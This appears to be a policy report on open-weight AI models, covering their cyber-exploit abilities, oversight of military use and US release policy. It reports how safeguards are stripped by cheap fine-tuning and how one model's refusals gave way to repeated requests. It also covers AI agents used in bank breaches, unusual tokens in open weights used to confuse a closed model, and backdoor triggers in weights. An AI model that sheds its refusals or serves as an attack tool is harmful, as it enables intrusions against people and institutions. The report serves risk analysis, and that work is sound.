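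Open weights remove those obstacles. The advisory lists gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI's small open-weight model, among Moonshot's sources. Moonshot could have run it privately and trained on the probabilities it assigned to every possible token, which carry more information than the finished text. Moonshot probably gained much less from such a small model than from Claude Fable 5, but a far more capable open model would be more useful for training.

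### What Zhipu's newest model can do

The evidence on cyber attacks has changed most since Kapoor and colleagues wrote. An attacker has to find a flaw in a program and then write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to break in. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to its Mythos Preview model because the model could do both. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that the company worried most about the model's ability to combine partial exploits into a complete attack.

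Zhipu, a Chinese company also known as Z.ai, announced GLM-5.3 four months later. It held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model, then released them under the MIT licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The model's 320 billion weights would take up 160 gigabytes at 4 bits each, so it can run on three or four data-centre GPUs.

In Zhipu's tests, GLM-5.3 was about as good at finding flaws as Anthropic's Mythos 5, the June successor to Mythos Preview, but clearly worse at exploiting them. On CyberGym, which tests finding flaws and confirming that they are real, the journalists Baptista and Chen report that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. On ExploitBench, which tests exploit writing, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78%. In another test, GLM-5.3 fell further behind when the models had more time. It completed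 105 exploit tasks in two hours and 130 in six, while Mythos 5 completed 181 and 247.

Zhipu's newest model was still a large advance for an open model. Kimi K3, which CAISI had found better than GLM-5.2, scored 32% on ExploitBench in the institute's tests. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that an unnamed American developer judged Zhipu's model comparable to Mythos Preview at building complete exploits on its own. NIST called Zhipu's model the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far.

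Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits. Firefox's makers publish the source code of a fix before the update reaches users, and anyone who studies the code in that interval can work out what the flaw was. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could produce working exploits for six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Visiting a malicious website was enough to let an attacker copy files from the user's computer.

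Skilled people could already do this, so the marginal effect is to make it cheaper and faster. The danger grows with the time between a fix's release and its installation. That should concern agencies with isolated networks, where administrators carry updates across by hand. A browser on such a network cannot visit the attacker's website, but an infected document could exploit flaws in other software there.

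### Cheap attempts without safeguards

A developer's safeguards do little to limit the use of open weights. The House committee estimates that someone can remove them from Zhipu's model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. There may be few safeguards to remove in the first place. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks in a test by the non-profit SaferAI. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a task when Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it, but repeating the request was enough to overcome the refusal.

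The best closed models for cyber work are available only to vetted organisations, and the public versions come with filters. An unfiltered open model may therefore be the most useful one a criminal can get, even if it is a few months behind the best closed models.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a long simulated attack using 100 million tokens at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. At those prices, an attacker could make 71 attempts with DeepSeek for the cost of one with Claude. If each attempt had an independent 3% chance of success, at least one of the 71 would succeed about 88% of the time (1 − 0.97⁷¹). In practice the attempts would not be fully independent, because a model that lacks a necessary skill will fail every time. Making that many attempts would also be more likely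 to set off an alarm.

### How many months of warning defenders get

Several groups have estimated how long open models take to reach the cyber abilities of closed ones. AISI regards this lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to find and fix flaws before the same abilities become available without safeguards.

In July 2026 AISI put open models' lag behind closed ones at four to seven months, down from six to ten in most of 2025. AISI tested models on 70 short tasks, such as analysing a program without its source code, and on several simulated networks. One network had no active defenders and required a chain of 32 steps across about 20 computers, which AISI estimates would take an expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 on the short tasks but only the older Opus 4.5 on this network. CAISI also found GLM-5.2's cyber abilities similar to those of Opus 4.6.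 The Decoder reports that a Lyptus Research study measured how long tasks take people and found that open models trailed by about 5.7 months.

The House committee's comparison with Mythos Preview implies a lag of about five months for GLM-5.3. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) gives a lag of six to seven months for the same model.

| Source | Open-weight model | Closed model or level it matched | Lag |
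|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| Lyptus Research | Open models in general | Closed models in general | 5.7 months |
| Developer cited by the House Homeland Security Committee | GLM-5.3 | Mythos Preview | About 5 months |
| Lee and Barry | GLM-5.3 | Best closed models on Epoch's cyber index | 6–7 months |

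One reason for the difference is that Epoch AI's cyber index averages about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploit writing, where GLM-5.3 is relatively weak. The developer that the committee cites made a single comparison, and "comparable" is a loose term.

Another reason is that closed models advanced in a jump. By Epoch's index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend, so a small difference in an open model's score can add two months to its apparent lag. An open model that scores slightly above Mythos Preview looks less than five months behind, while one that scores slightly below it may only match models from February or earlier, and so look more than six months behind.

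Whether the two estimates agree also depends on the starting date. Six to seven months before Zhipu's August announcement is January or February. If the count starts instead from 16 October, when Epoch published its estimate, it goes back to between mid-March and mid-April. Mythos Preview was announced on 7 April, so the two estimates would then agree.

The committee concludes that Chinese models can no longer be assumed to be six months behind in cyber work. This is reasonable as a warning about particular skills but too strong as a claim about the average lag, which Epoch AI estimates is at least six months. Open models also seem relatively weak at cyber work, since Epoch found an average lag of only four months on its index of general ability.

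The risk from open release can grow even if open-weight models stay equally far behind closed ones. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that, five months after Anthropic introduced Mythos 5, the newer Chinese model matched it on three new simulated networks. The lag was roughly unchanged, but anyone could now download a more capable model.

### The bank breaches in South Korea

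The strongest evidence of real harm comes from South Korea, where a series of breaches at banks came to light on 30 September 2026. *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records* (Park, 2026) reports that the number of breached financial firms had risen from seven to 16 by mid-October, including four large banks. The attackers had obtained about 100,000 personal records, which included names, contact details and national registration numbers. Regulators found no sign that they had taken account or card numbers.

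Investigators of hacks on South Korean banks found traces of ARTEX, a Chinese AI tool that looks for weaknesses in a network and plans a route into it. The House committee cites public reports that a DeepSeek model powered the tool. *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (Lee, 2026) reports that the hacks affected about 25,000 customers at Shinhan Bank, 119 at KB Kookmin and 89 at Hana. *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026) quotes President Lee Jae Myung as saying that it had become possible to hack with AI even without specialised skills.

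The case does not show how much open weights contributed. DeepSeek both publishes its models and sells access to them. If the attacker paid for the hosted service, the attack would have been possible without published weights, though DeepSeek would have had a chance to notice it. The attacker was still unidentified in October, and regulators did not know whether one group was responsible for all the breaches.

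Many of the firms were also poorly protected. Regulators inspected 555 financial companies and found deficiencies at 130, such as missing security updates and no round-the-clock monitoring. A competent hacker could probably have broken into some of these without AI, but AI lets an attacker try more targets. A person who spent one day on each company would need more than two working years to examine all 555, whereas copies of an AI agent can examine many at once.

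The inspections found that nearly a quarter of these companies had not taken even basic precautions, despite repeated warnings from regulators. This is also relevant to Kapoor and colleagues' 2024 assumption that defenders would invest in better tools, because better defensive models will not help a company that does not install updates.

### Has the danger been exaggerated?

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued in early autumn that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos Preview's weights in April. Lambert reasoned that GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level, and that more than a month after its release there was little public evidence that much had changed.

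A rush of newly disclosed flaws in widely used software followed, which some called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by the earlier argument but admits to being nervous about it, and no longer considers "fine" the right word for an expensive period of repairs. Lambert still points out that an exploit is only one stage of an attack. In the Firefox case, the attacker also has to get people to visit the website.

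The evidence from October is hard to interpret. Defenders disclose flaws to fix them, so a rise in disclosures may mean that AI is helping defenders more than attackers. The evidence also does not show which models people used. A month was too short to test Lambert's original claim, because a careful intruder may go unnoticed for longer.

Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues that the debate about withholding closed models is over because nobody can now restrict offensive cyber abilities to well-intentioned users. He takes this to be the reasoning behind a June warning from the Five Eyes countries' cybersecurity agencies, which urged organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. His argument is persuasive for abilities that are already public, but the next increase in ability could still give adversaries something new.

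### OpenAI plays the attacker

A developer can estimate some of the marginal risk before it publishes a model. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss in 2025 by trying to make the model as dangerous as it could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes how the researchers trained gpt-oss to stop refusing, then trained it further on biology tasks with a web browser and on hacking exercises.

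Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" threshold for biological and cyber danger. The altered gpt-oss was slightly better at biology than other open models but did not advance the state of the art by much. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

OpenAI's method is much better than testing only the original model, because it assumes attackers will remove the safeguards. The company also had more expertise and computing power than most criminals. But calling this the "worst case" is an overstatement, since a later attacker may have better training methods.

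GLM-5.3 shows that further training can add a lot to a model's cyber abilities. According to Zhipu's model card, *GLM-5.3*, the model uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, released two months earlier, but more than doubles GLM-5.2's results on exploit benchmarks. Estimates of GLM-5.2's danger based on its original scores would have missed this potential. Zhipu writes that the cyber abilities developed faster than it expected, which is compatible with the report in Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) that the company had deliberately let the model practise cyber tasks.

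Test results also depend on how much computing the model is allowed to use. Lyptus Research found that with two million tokens, GPT-5.3 Codex could handle attack tasks that take a person 3.1 hours, and with ten million, tasks that take 10.5 hours. A developer that tests with a low token limit may therefore greatly underestimate what an attacker could do by running the model for longer.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

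A developer can try to prevent a model from learning dangerous facts instead of teaching the finished model to refuse. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by removing documents about biological threats from the training data, then training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training, and the models did as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated subjects.

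The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times the resistance that earlier protections had offered. However, they could still use dangerous information if someone included it in the prompt, for example through a search tool.

Rathi and Radford got stronger results in *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering* (2026) by removing individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. They used medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. Their largest models would have needed about 7,000 times as much computing to reach the same medical ability with filtered data as with unfiltered data. The method became more effective as the models grew, though even the largest was small by current standards.

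Filtering training data suits subjects in which the danger comes from specialised facts that most users don't need. It is less promising for cyber attack, because writing exploits draws on general programming skill, and a developer that removed everything useful to a hacker would have a poor coding model. A determined state could also collect the missing documents and train the model on them for longer than these researchers did.

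Filtering can remove facts that a defence agency may need, for example to protect troops against biological weapons. The agency can supply those facts as documents with each question, but an adversary who has the right documents can do the same.

### If a better Chinese model is already public

Suppose the best Chinese open-weight model matches the closed models of three months ago, and an American company is considering releasing one that matches those of six months ago. Raschka measured similar lags for Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon's Ergo.

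If a single scale can measure ability and every adversary can use both models, an adversary will use the better one. The best available open model is three months behind both before and after the American release. The release therefore adds nothing to the adversary's ability, and its marginal risk is zero.

Releasing an American model can give adversaries something new if it is better than the available Chinese model at a dangerous skill, even if it is behind on average. If the gap between the two varied across skills according to a normal distribution, with the American model three months behind on average and a standard deviation of three months, the American model would be ahead in about 16% of skills. A developer therefore has to test each dangerous skill rather than rely on the average. It should also compare models of similar size, because a weaker model that runs on a laptop may be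 more useful to some attackers than a stronger one that needs a data centre.

The calculation also assumes that Chinese companies will keep publishing, but Beijing has proposed restricting exports of some advanced models. If Chinese releases stopped today and American ones continued at the same lag, the American models would catch up in three months. After a year, the best American open model would be nine months of progress ahead of the last Chinese one, entirely because of American releases.

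Small additions can also add up to a large one. If five developers in turn each release a model 10% more capable than the last, each can truthfully say that it has added little, but together they have raised publicly available capability by 61% (1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61). Comparing each release with what was public a year earlier would reveal this increase, but not which developer was responsible.

Finally, adversaries can gain from a model without using its abilities. If American forces build their systems on the new model, a foreign intelligence service can use its own copy to prepare attacks on those systems. The Chinese model would be little help, however capable, because the service needs the model its target runs.

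## What outsiders can and cannot check

University researchers, journalists, allied governments and legislators' staff can download and study an agency's base model, just as foreign intelligence services can. How much they can learn from it depends on whether they want to examine the base model, the adapted system or the way people use it.

The adapted system is what the agency builds from the base model, including any fine-tuned weights, the written instructions, the documents the software can search and the actions it may take without approval. Use covers the questions people ask, how carefully they check the answers and what they decide as a result. Publishing weights lets outsiders examine only the base model, whereas most public concern is about how the military uses AI.

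### From a public download to a secret tool

Nvidia's Nemotron models are a useful example because they are public and Nvidia has agreed to provide them for the Pentagon's classified networks. No public evidence shows that they run there yet, so the following case is hypothetical.

Suppose an intelligence unit wants a tool that reads reports and lists buildings that may be weapons depots. A contractor fine-tunes Nemotron on public military manuals. The unit then trains that model further on secret reports, which makes the new weights secret too. It connects the model to a document library and gives the finished tool to its analysts. An officer uses one of the tool's lists to choose a target.

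The table gives estimates of what each group could normally see under American practice. The inspector general, the Pentagon's internal watchdog, can audit programmes and question staff.

| Step | Researchers and the public | Allied governments | Inspector general | Legislators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia publishes the base model | Everything in the release | The same | The same | The same |
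| A contractor fine-tunes it on public manuals | Whatever the contractor advertises | Whatever the contractor offers them | The contract and the test results | The budget, and details on request |
| The unit trains it on secret reports | Nothing | The model, if they may see all the reports | The model and its test results | Briefings for the defence and intelligence committees |
| The unit adds instructions, documents and permissions | Nothing | Whatever the unit shares | The settings and the security approval | The same briefings, if members know to ask |
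| An analyst gets a list and an officer acts on it | Perhaps a destroyed building | The intelligence, often without its origin | The logs, if the unit kept them | Reports that the law requires, or a briefing after an incident |

An allied air force might receive the location of a depot without learning that a language model had suggested it. Its engineers could test Nemotron thoroughly, but they would not know that it was the model used.

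Tests of the base model can also mislead people about the system built on it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b refused nearly all the sensitive questions that Army veterans wrote for EdgeRunner, but EdgeRunner's altered versions answered most of them. An outsider with only the public model would have predicted that soldiers using the altered versions would get constant refusals.

Some faults in a base model survive adaptation, so finding one is a good reason to ask the agency whether its own version has it, but not proof that it does.

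### The argument from open-source software

People who argue that openness improves security often start from a rule that the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs set out in 1883. He argued that an encryption system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Designs tend to leak, and changing a key is much easier than replacing every machine.

For ordinary programs, the Department of Defense's *Software Development and Open Source Software* (2022) tells officials to use existing government or open-source software before they buy proprietary products. One reason it gives is that "continuous and broad peer-review" of public source code helps find defects that a small development team might miss.

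The policy also warns that adversaries could insert malicious code into software that outsiders maintain, and that careless sharing could reveal American innovations. It generally rules out open release for "critical technology", such as a novel component with an important military application. So even the department's case for open source assumes that some parts of a system will stay secret. The Department of Defense's later memo *Accelerating Secure Software* calls widespread use of open-source software "a significant and ongoing challenge".

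Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, extends the argument to AI. "Safety and security is frankly enhanced with open-source," he told the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, as TechSpot reported. Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026) reports his argument that outside researchers can inspect open models, expose their weaknesses and build defences. He also warns that relying on one model would give the world a single point of failure. Two days later, Nvidia, Microsoft, Palantir and other companies made the same claim about safety in an open letter with 25 signatories, according to Fortune (2026).

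Nvidia sells the chips that people need to run downloaded models, and Huang told Axios that free AI should be great for chips. His argument about a single point of failure is still sound if open release leads agencies to choose different models. If they all choose the same one, the problem remains because an attack on the shared base model may work on many of their systems.

### How weights differ from source code

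Kerckhoffs's principle is easy to misapply to AI. Designers who follow it assume that the enemy knows the system, but they do not have to publish anything. The NSA, for example, has kept some of its encryption algorithms secret for decades. The principle also relies on a key that the owner can replace, and a language model has no equivalent. If an attacker finds wording that makes a model leak passwords, the agency using it cannot fix the problem by replacing a key.

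An agency can still apply the principle to the software around the model. For example, the software could show the model only documents the user may read and require a person to approve every outgoing message. An attacker who knew the base model perfectly would still need that person to approve the message containing a leaked report.

Peer review is harder to transfer, because reviewers must be able to read what they review. The Pentagon's policy defines open-source software as software with "human readable source code", a definition that weights alone do not meet. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares open-weight models to proprietary desktop software, which customers can run on their own computers without seeing how it was written. It compares only fully open models to open-source software.

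Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues argue in *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) that the comparison with open-source software fails even for fully open models. A user of open-source software can read the code, compile it and confirm that the result matches the program the developer distributes. A user of a fully open model has the weights, the data and the training code, but cannot easily confirm that the data and code produced the weights, because training the same model twice gives different weights. This happens partly because the chips do not always perform their calculations in the same order.

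Few people could afford to check a model by repeating its training. At $2 per chip-hour, the 2.1 million chip-hours behind the larger gpt-oss model would cost about $4.2 million, and the result still wouldn't match the original. Researchers have developed cheaper ways to verify training, but Zingg and colleagues report that one of the most promising has worked only on models with about a billion weights. Another uses secure chips to certify the training, so the user has to trust the chip maker instead of the developer.

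Reviewers cannot work out what a model's weights do in the way they can with the code of ordinary software. In March 2024 the engineer Andres Freund noticed that logging in to a computer took about half a second too long. He traced the delay to a backdoor in XZ Utils, an open-source compression program, which a contributor had added after spending about two years gaining the maintainer's trust. Public review had not kept the backdoor out, but once Freund raised the alarm, other people could work out what the code did, and distributors returned to a clean version within days.

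A researcher who discovered a trigger in a model might not know which weights to change. Zingg and colleagues find that quick remedies, such as further safety training, are unreliable, and that a robust repair probably requires retraining the model. It would also be hard to prove who was responsible, since the developer could say that someone else had poisoned the training data. A corrected release would not fix the copies people had already downloaded.

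In July 2026, Nvidia launched an alliance to keep open models secure. In its announcement, quoted in Semafor's *Nvidia launches new security initiative for open-source AI* (2026), it called for openness to come with "rigorous evaluation and rapid remediation". Evaluation is practical today, but nobody yet has a fix for flaws in the weights that is as quick and dependable as a software patch.

These objections are strongest when the concern is criminals, who can leave out any filter the developer recommends. A military agency, by contrast, can add a filter to its own copy of the model, require staff to use it, and update it the day a flaw is reported. The agency therefore benefits from outsiders' reports even if nobody can repair the weights.

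Openness may also deter a dishonest developer who fears outside scrutiny. Zingg and colleagues accept this possibility but warn that it can create a false sense of security. They conclude that users of a fully open model still have to trust the developer to a significant degree.

### What researchers found in public weights

Huang is right that outsiders find things in open models. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared the internal calculations of models from different developers. They trained a small network to break down each model's activity into thousands of "features", patterns that often correspond to a recognisable idea. They reserved some features for each model alone, which pushed the network to find what each had that the other lacked.

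The researchers did not specify in advance which features the network should identify. In Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and a DeepSeek model, it found features for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. In Meta's Llama 3.1 it found one for American exceptionalism, and in gpt-oss-20b a mechanism for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. The researchers then strengthened or weakened the features to test whether the models' answers changed. Adjusting the party-alignment feature switched censorship on and off, and strengthening the American exceptionalism feature made Llama assert American superiority.

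With a closed service, outsiders could not have seen the mechanism, but they could still have seen some of the behaviour. Anyone can ask a chatbot about Tiananmen Square and notice an evasive answer. Researchers who look inside the model may find a tendency nobody thought to test for. But the method also raises false alarms. In simulations, Jiralerspong and Bricken's version found more of the true differences than the standard one, but usually flagged more false ones too.

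Closed developers can use such methods on their own models. Anthropic used a related comparison to track how Claude 4.5 Sonnet changed during training, but outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's account of what it found.

Public weights also help researchers find the cause of a fault. CrowdStrike could trace DeepSeek R1's political bias in coding to the weights because it ran them without an outside filter. A customer of a closed service could have measured the same difference in code quality, but would not have known which component caused it.

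Outsiders can use an open model's weights to find flaws in a closed one. OpenAI uses the same list of about 200,000 tokens for gpt-oss and GPT-5. In September 2025 an independent researcher examined the numbers that gpt-oss stores for each token and picked out tokens with unusual values. GPT-5 mishandled some of them. When asked to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", it returned a word in Malayalam, an Indian language. Other unusual tokens were phrases from Chinese gambling and pornography sites. GPT-5 could translate some of these phrases, which suggests that they were in its training data.

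Someone without the weights could have found these tokens by trying all 200,000 on GPT-5, but the researcher used the weights to make a short list. An attacker who wanted to confuse a system built on either model could do the same.

These discoveries showed researchers how the models behave, but revealed nothing about any military system, including which armed forces use the models or whether anyone relied on a faulty answer.

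### The Pentagon's request for "minimal refusal rates"

The most revealing recent disclosure about military use came from documents and concerned a closed model. With help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, The Intercept sued under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to request government records. Biddle (2026) reports in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that one of the documents The Intercept obtained contained a request to OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates".

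The phrase appears in an expanded version of OpenAI's 2025 contract, labelled P00003. In a separate document dated 6 February 2026, OpenAI and the government agreed to a version with that number. OpenAI says that the text The Intercept received was an early draft, that it rejected the wording and that the department agreed to remove it.

The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that the text was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. The Chinese site Ifeng Tech reported on 9 September 2026 that a Pentagon spokesman, Jacob Bliss, had later said the wording was not in any current contract with OpenAI. His statement does not rule out that an earlier contract contained it.

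The documents therefore prove that the Pentagon wanted a model that rarely refuses, but not that OpenAI agreed to supply one. Access to the weights of a public OpenAI model would not have settled the question, because the request was for a special military version. The public GPT-5.2 refused nearly all of the veterans' questions, but nobody outside the government and its suppliers can say how often the military's version refuses.

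The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes the rest of the material, more than 400 pages on deals with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Under the contracts, the companies are to brief the Pentagon on AI strategy and forecast the risks of their own products, which Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute sees as a conflict of interest. An amendment of 27 February allows OpenAI engineers to work in "warfighting support settings", including the headquarters that direct operations.

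That amendment also has a section called "System Oversight", but the government blacked out all of it. The documents released for Google and xAI contain no such section. This is weak evidence that those companies accepted less oversight, since The Intercept was still waiting for their contracts covering classified networks.

Developers may know little more than the public about particular operations. Dario Amodei told Bloomberg News that he did not know whether Anthropic's tools had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren. A developer that offers its model as a free download is even less likely to know than a vendor under contract, such as Anthropic.

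Open weights could make this kind of reporting harder. A unit can retrain an open-weight model without asking the developer, so there may be no negotiation for a journalist to uncover. If the unit hires a contractor, a journalist can request the contract, but if its own engineers do the work, the only records may be internal files. The law covers those files too, but a journalist has to suspect they exist before requesting them, and the government can withhold them if they are classified.

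### Inventories, tests and audits

Other checks on military AI do not depend on journalists, but each covers only part of the system or its use. In *The Business of Military AI*, Toh and Ayoub (2026) of the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute that campaigns for civil liberties, describe many of these gaps. The table summarises the main checks.

| Check | What it covers | Who sees the results | Main exemption or gap |
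|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian AI inventories | Agencies' uses of AI | The public | The Defense Department and intelligence agencies are exempt |
| National security AI inventories | "High-impact" uses | Officials inside the agency | No duty to give them to Congress or the public |
| Reviews of autonomous weapons | Weapons that select and attack targets | Senior Pentagon officials | Waivers for urgent military need |
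| Operational tests | Major weapons systems | The department and Congress | Ordinary chatbots are mostly outside its scope |
| Inspector general audits | Programmes the inspector chooses | The public, with secrets removed | The defence secretary can block some audits |
| Software records | AI models used to write or test software | Officials inside the department | No duty to publish them |

Civilian agencies publish yearly lists of their AI uses, which usually give a purpose and sometimes a supplier. A researcher who finds an open-weight model in one of these lists can test it for that purpose. The military's lists are secret. Unclassified spending reportedly covered more than 800 military AI projects as of 2023.

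A 2024 memorandum by President Biden requires the national security inventories. In March 2026, the Trump administration was still deciding how to update it. The memorandum also requires agencies to test high-impact systems and assess their risks. But an agency's chief AI officer can waive these duties for a year at a time, as often as necessary, including when meeting them would seriously impede critical operations. Toh and Ayoub object that nobody outside the agency has to check whether it complies.

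Autonomous weapons have separate rules. Senior officials must review such a weapon before development and again before troops receive it. The Pentagon disclosed in 2019 that no weapon had ever needed this review, and in 2023 it declined to say whether that was still true. Since 2025 it has had to report any waivers to the congressional defence committees, with the reasons and the duration. These rules probably wouldn't cover the imaginary depot-finding tool, because an officer, not the software, chooses the target.

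Testing could show whether such a tool works in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon has weakened the operational test office responsible for its largest programmes. Hegseth halved the staff of the office, which oversees 268 weapons systems, and ended its contractor support. In comments to DefenseScoop republished by the AI Now Institute, Khlaaf sees the cuts as a signal to adopt AI faster without the checks that have existed since the 1980s.

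The Pentagon also has trouble finding out how its suppliers' products work. A 2022 review by the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, found that contractors often left out basic details of how their algorithms worked and that the Pentagon was "dependent on vendors to self-monitor". Open weights would let officials test the base model themselves, but they would still need the contractor's permission to examine an adapted version that the contractor owns.

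The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), in force since 8 September, addresses part of this problem by requiring software teams to record which AI models, versions and important datasets they used to generate or test their software. These records could help an inspector general trace a fault to a particular model. The instruction also encourages teams to publish code that has no military application or other sensitivity, but code with a military application stays inside the department.

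An inspector general can examine how people use a system, which access to the weights would not reveal. In 2022 the Pentagon's inspector general audited an augmented-reality headset that Microsoft was developing for the Army under a contract worth up to $22 billion. The audit found that officials had not defined basic measures of whether soldiers would be comfortable using it in battle. The following year, when the programme had cost about $1.5 billion, a congressman disclosed that most soldiers had reported at least one physical impairment.

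Audits usually come late, and the inspector general has to choose a few programmes from hundreds. The defence secretary can also stop an audit that would require access to sensitive operational plans or intelligence, but has to explain the decision to Congress.

Legislators can combine this access with the public's ability to test open weights. If a committee learns in a closed session that a unit's tool is based on Nemotron, it can ask university researchers to test Nemotron on public documents similar to the unit's, then ask the unit whether its own version makes the same mistakes. The researchers would not need to see anything secret. The committee could ask them to test five models, including Nemotron, to avoid revealing which one the unit uses.

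## Choosing a policy on release

A government has five main options for open-weight models: fund domestic ones, leave release unrestricted and monitor the results, test models before release, restrict the release of the most capable ones, or restrict foreign ones. The US government can decide what American developers publish and which models Americans use, but it cannot stop a Chinese company from releasing a model. The armed forces benefit from a good supply of models they may lawfully use, but they are worse off if their enemies gain more from the same releases.

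### What two administrations decided

In July 2024 the US Commerce Department published a report on open-weight models that President Biden had requested. The department weighed the marginal risk of release and found too little evidence to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that officials collect evidence, check it against agreed warning signs, and keep the option of restricting later models.

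The Biden administration again chose not to restrict open weights in January 2025, when it issued an export rule called the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The rule would have required companies to get a licence to send the weights of the largest closed models, those trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations, to most countries. It exempted published weights. It also exempted closed models less capable than the best open one, because restricting them would achieve little when anyone could download a better model.

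The Trump administration announced the rule's repeal in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. It objected to the paperwork and to the limits on chip sales to friendly countries, not to the exemption for open weights. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 let developers decide whether to publish their models and promised them government support, including better access to computing power for start-ups and academics. The main reason was that American open models could become the standard in business and research abroad.

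Both administrations reached their conclusions before any open model could write exploits as well as Zhipu's GLM-5.3 does, so the conclusions may be out of date on cyber attacks.

### Monitoring, and how fast it has to be

Under the Commerce Department's approach, developers are free to publish their models while officials test them and collect reports of harm. The best argument for this approach is that people already benefit from open models, while much of the harm is still only predicted. Restricting the models early would take a working tool away from companies, laboratories and military units to prevent harm that may not happen.

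The main objection to monitoring is that attackers keep a model even if officials later find it dangerous. Monitoring can still inform the decision on whether to release the next model and warn defenders about a foreign one, but only if it is fast. Zhipu replaced GLM-5.2 with GLM-5.3 after two months, so a two-month assessment of GLM-5.2 would have described a superseded model.

Most of the six recommendations that CNAS made in June 2026 would speed up monitoring of Chinese models:

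- The Commerce Department would publish a security assessment within 72 hours of each release.
- CISA would issue alerts about the models and set up a centre where organisations share information on AI threats, which the AI Action Plan had already called for.
- The Commerce Department would set testing standards for cloud companies that host models from untrusted developers.
- The Energy Department would run a classified programme to attack and test the models.
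- The State Department would meet a core group of allies every month to share information and coordinate their response.
- The Commerce Department would report twice a year on China's AI industry.

CNAS bases these proposals on its study of seven Chinese developers. It wants officials to judge risk by what a model can do, regardless of whether an American model is better, because rankings make people complacent when the American lead grows and defeatist when it shrinks. This approach and the marginal-risk approach suit different decisions. Marginal risk is relevant to an American company considering a release, which needs to know what its model would add to those already public. A network administrator preparing for attacks needs to know what the attackers' best model can do, wherever it came from.

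### A voluntary test that exempts open models

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on advanced AI. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May.

The order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) tells officials to develop a classified test of how well models can carry out cyber attacks. The director of the NSA then decides which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before its planned release to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. The order rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence for publishing AI models.

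Testing before release makes the most sense for open-weight models, because the developer cannot withdraw the weights if a later test goes badly. Yet the administration exempted these models. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reports that the framework officials discussed with AI companies on 4 August applies only to closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reports the exemption.

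The exemption probably makes little difference for now, because the best American open model is about six months behind the best closed ones and is unlikely to meet the threshold. It would matter if an American company published a model as good at hacking as the best closed ones. A test would be most useful in that case. Zhipu's two-week testing period for GLM-5.3 suggests that a developer of open weights can accommodate a short review.

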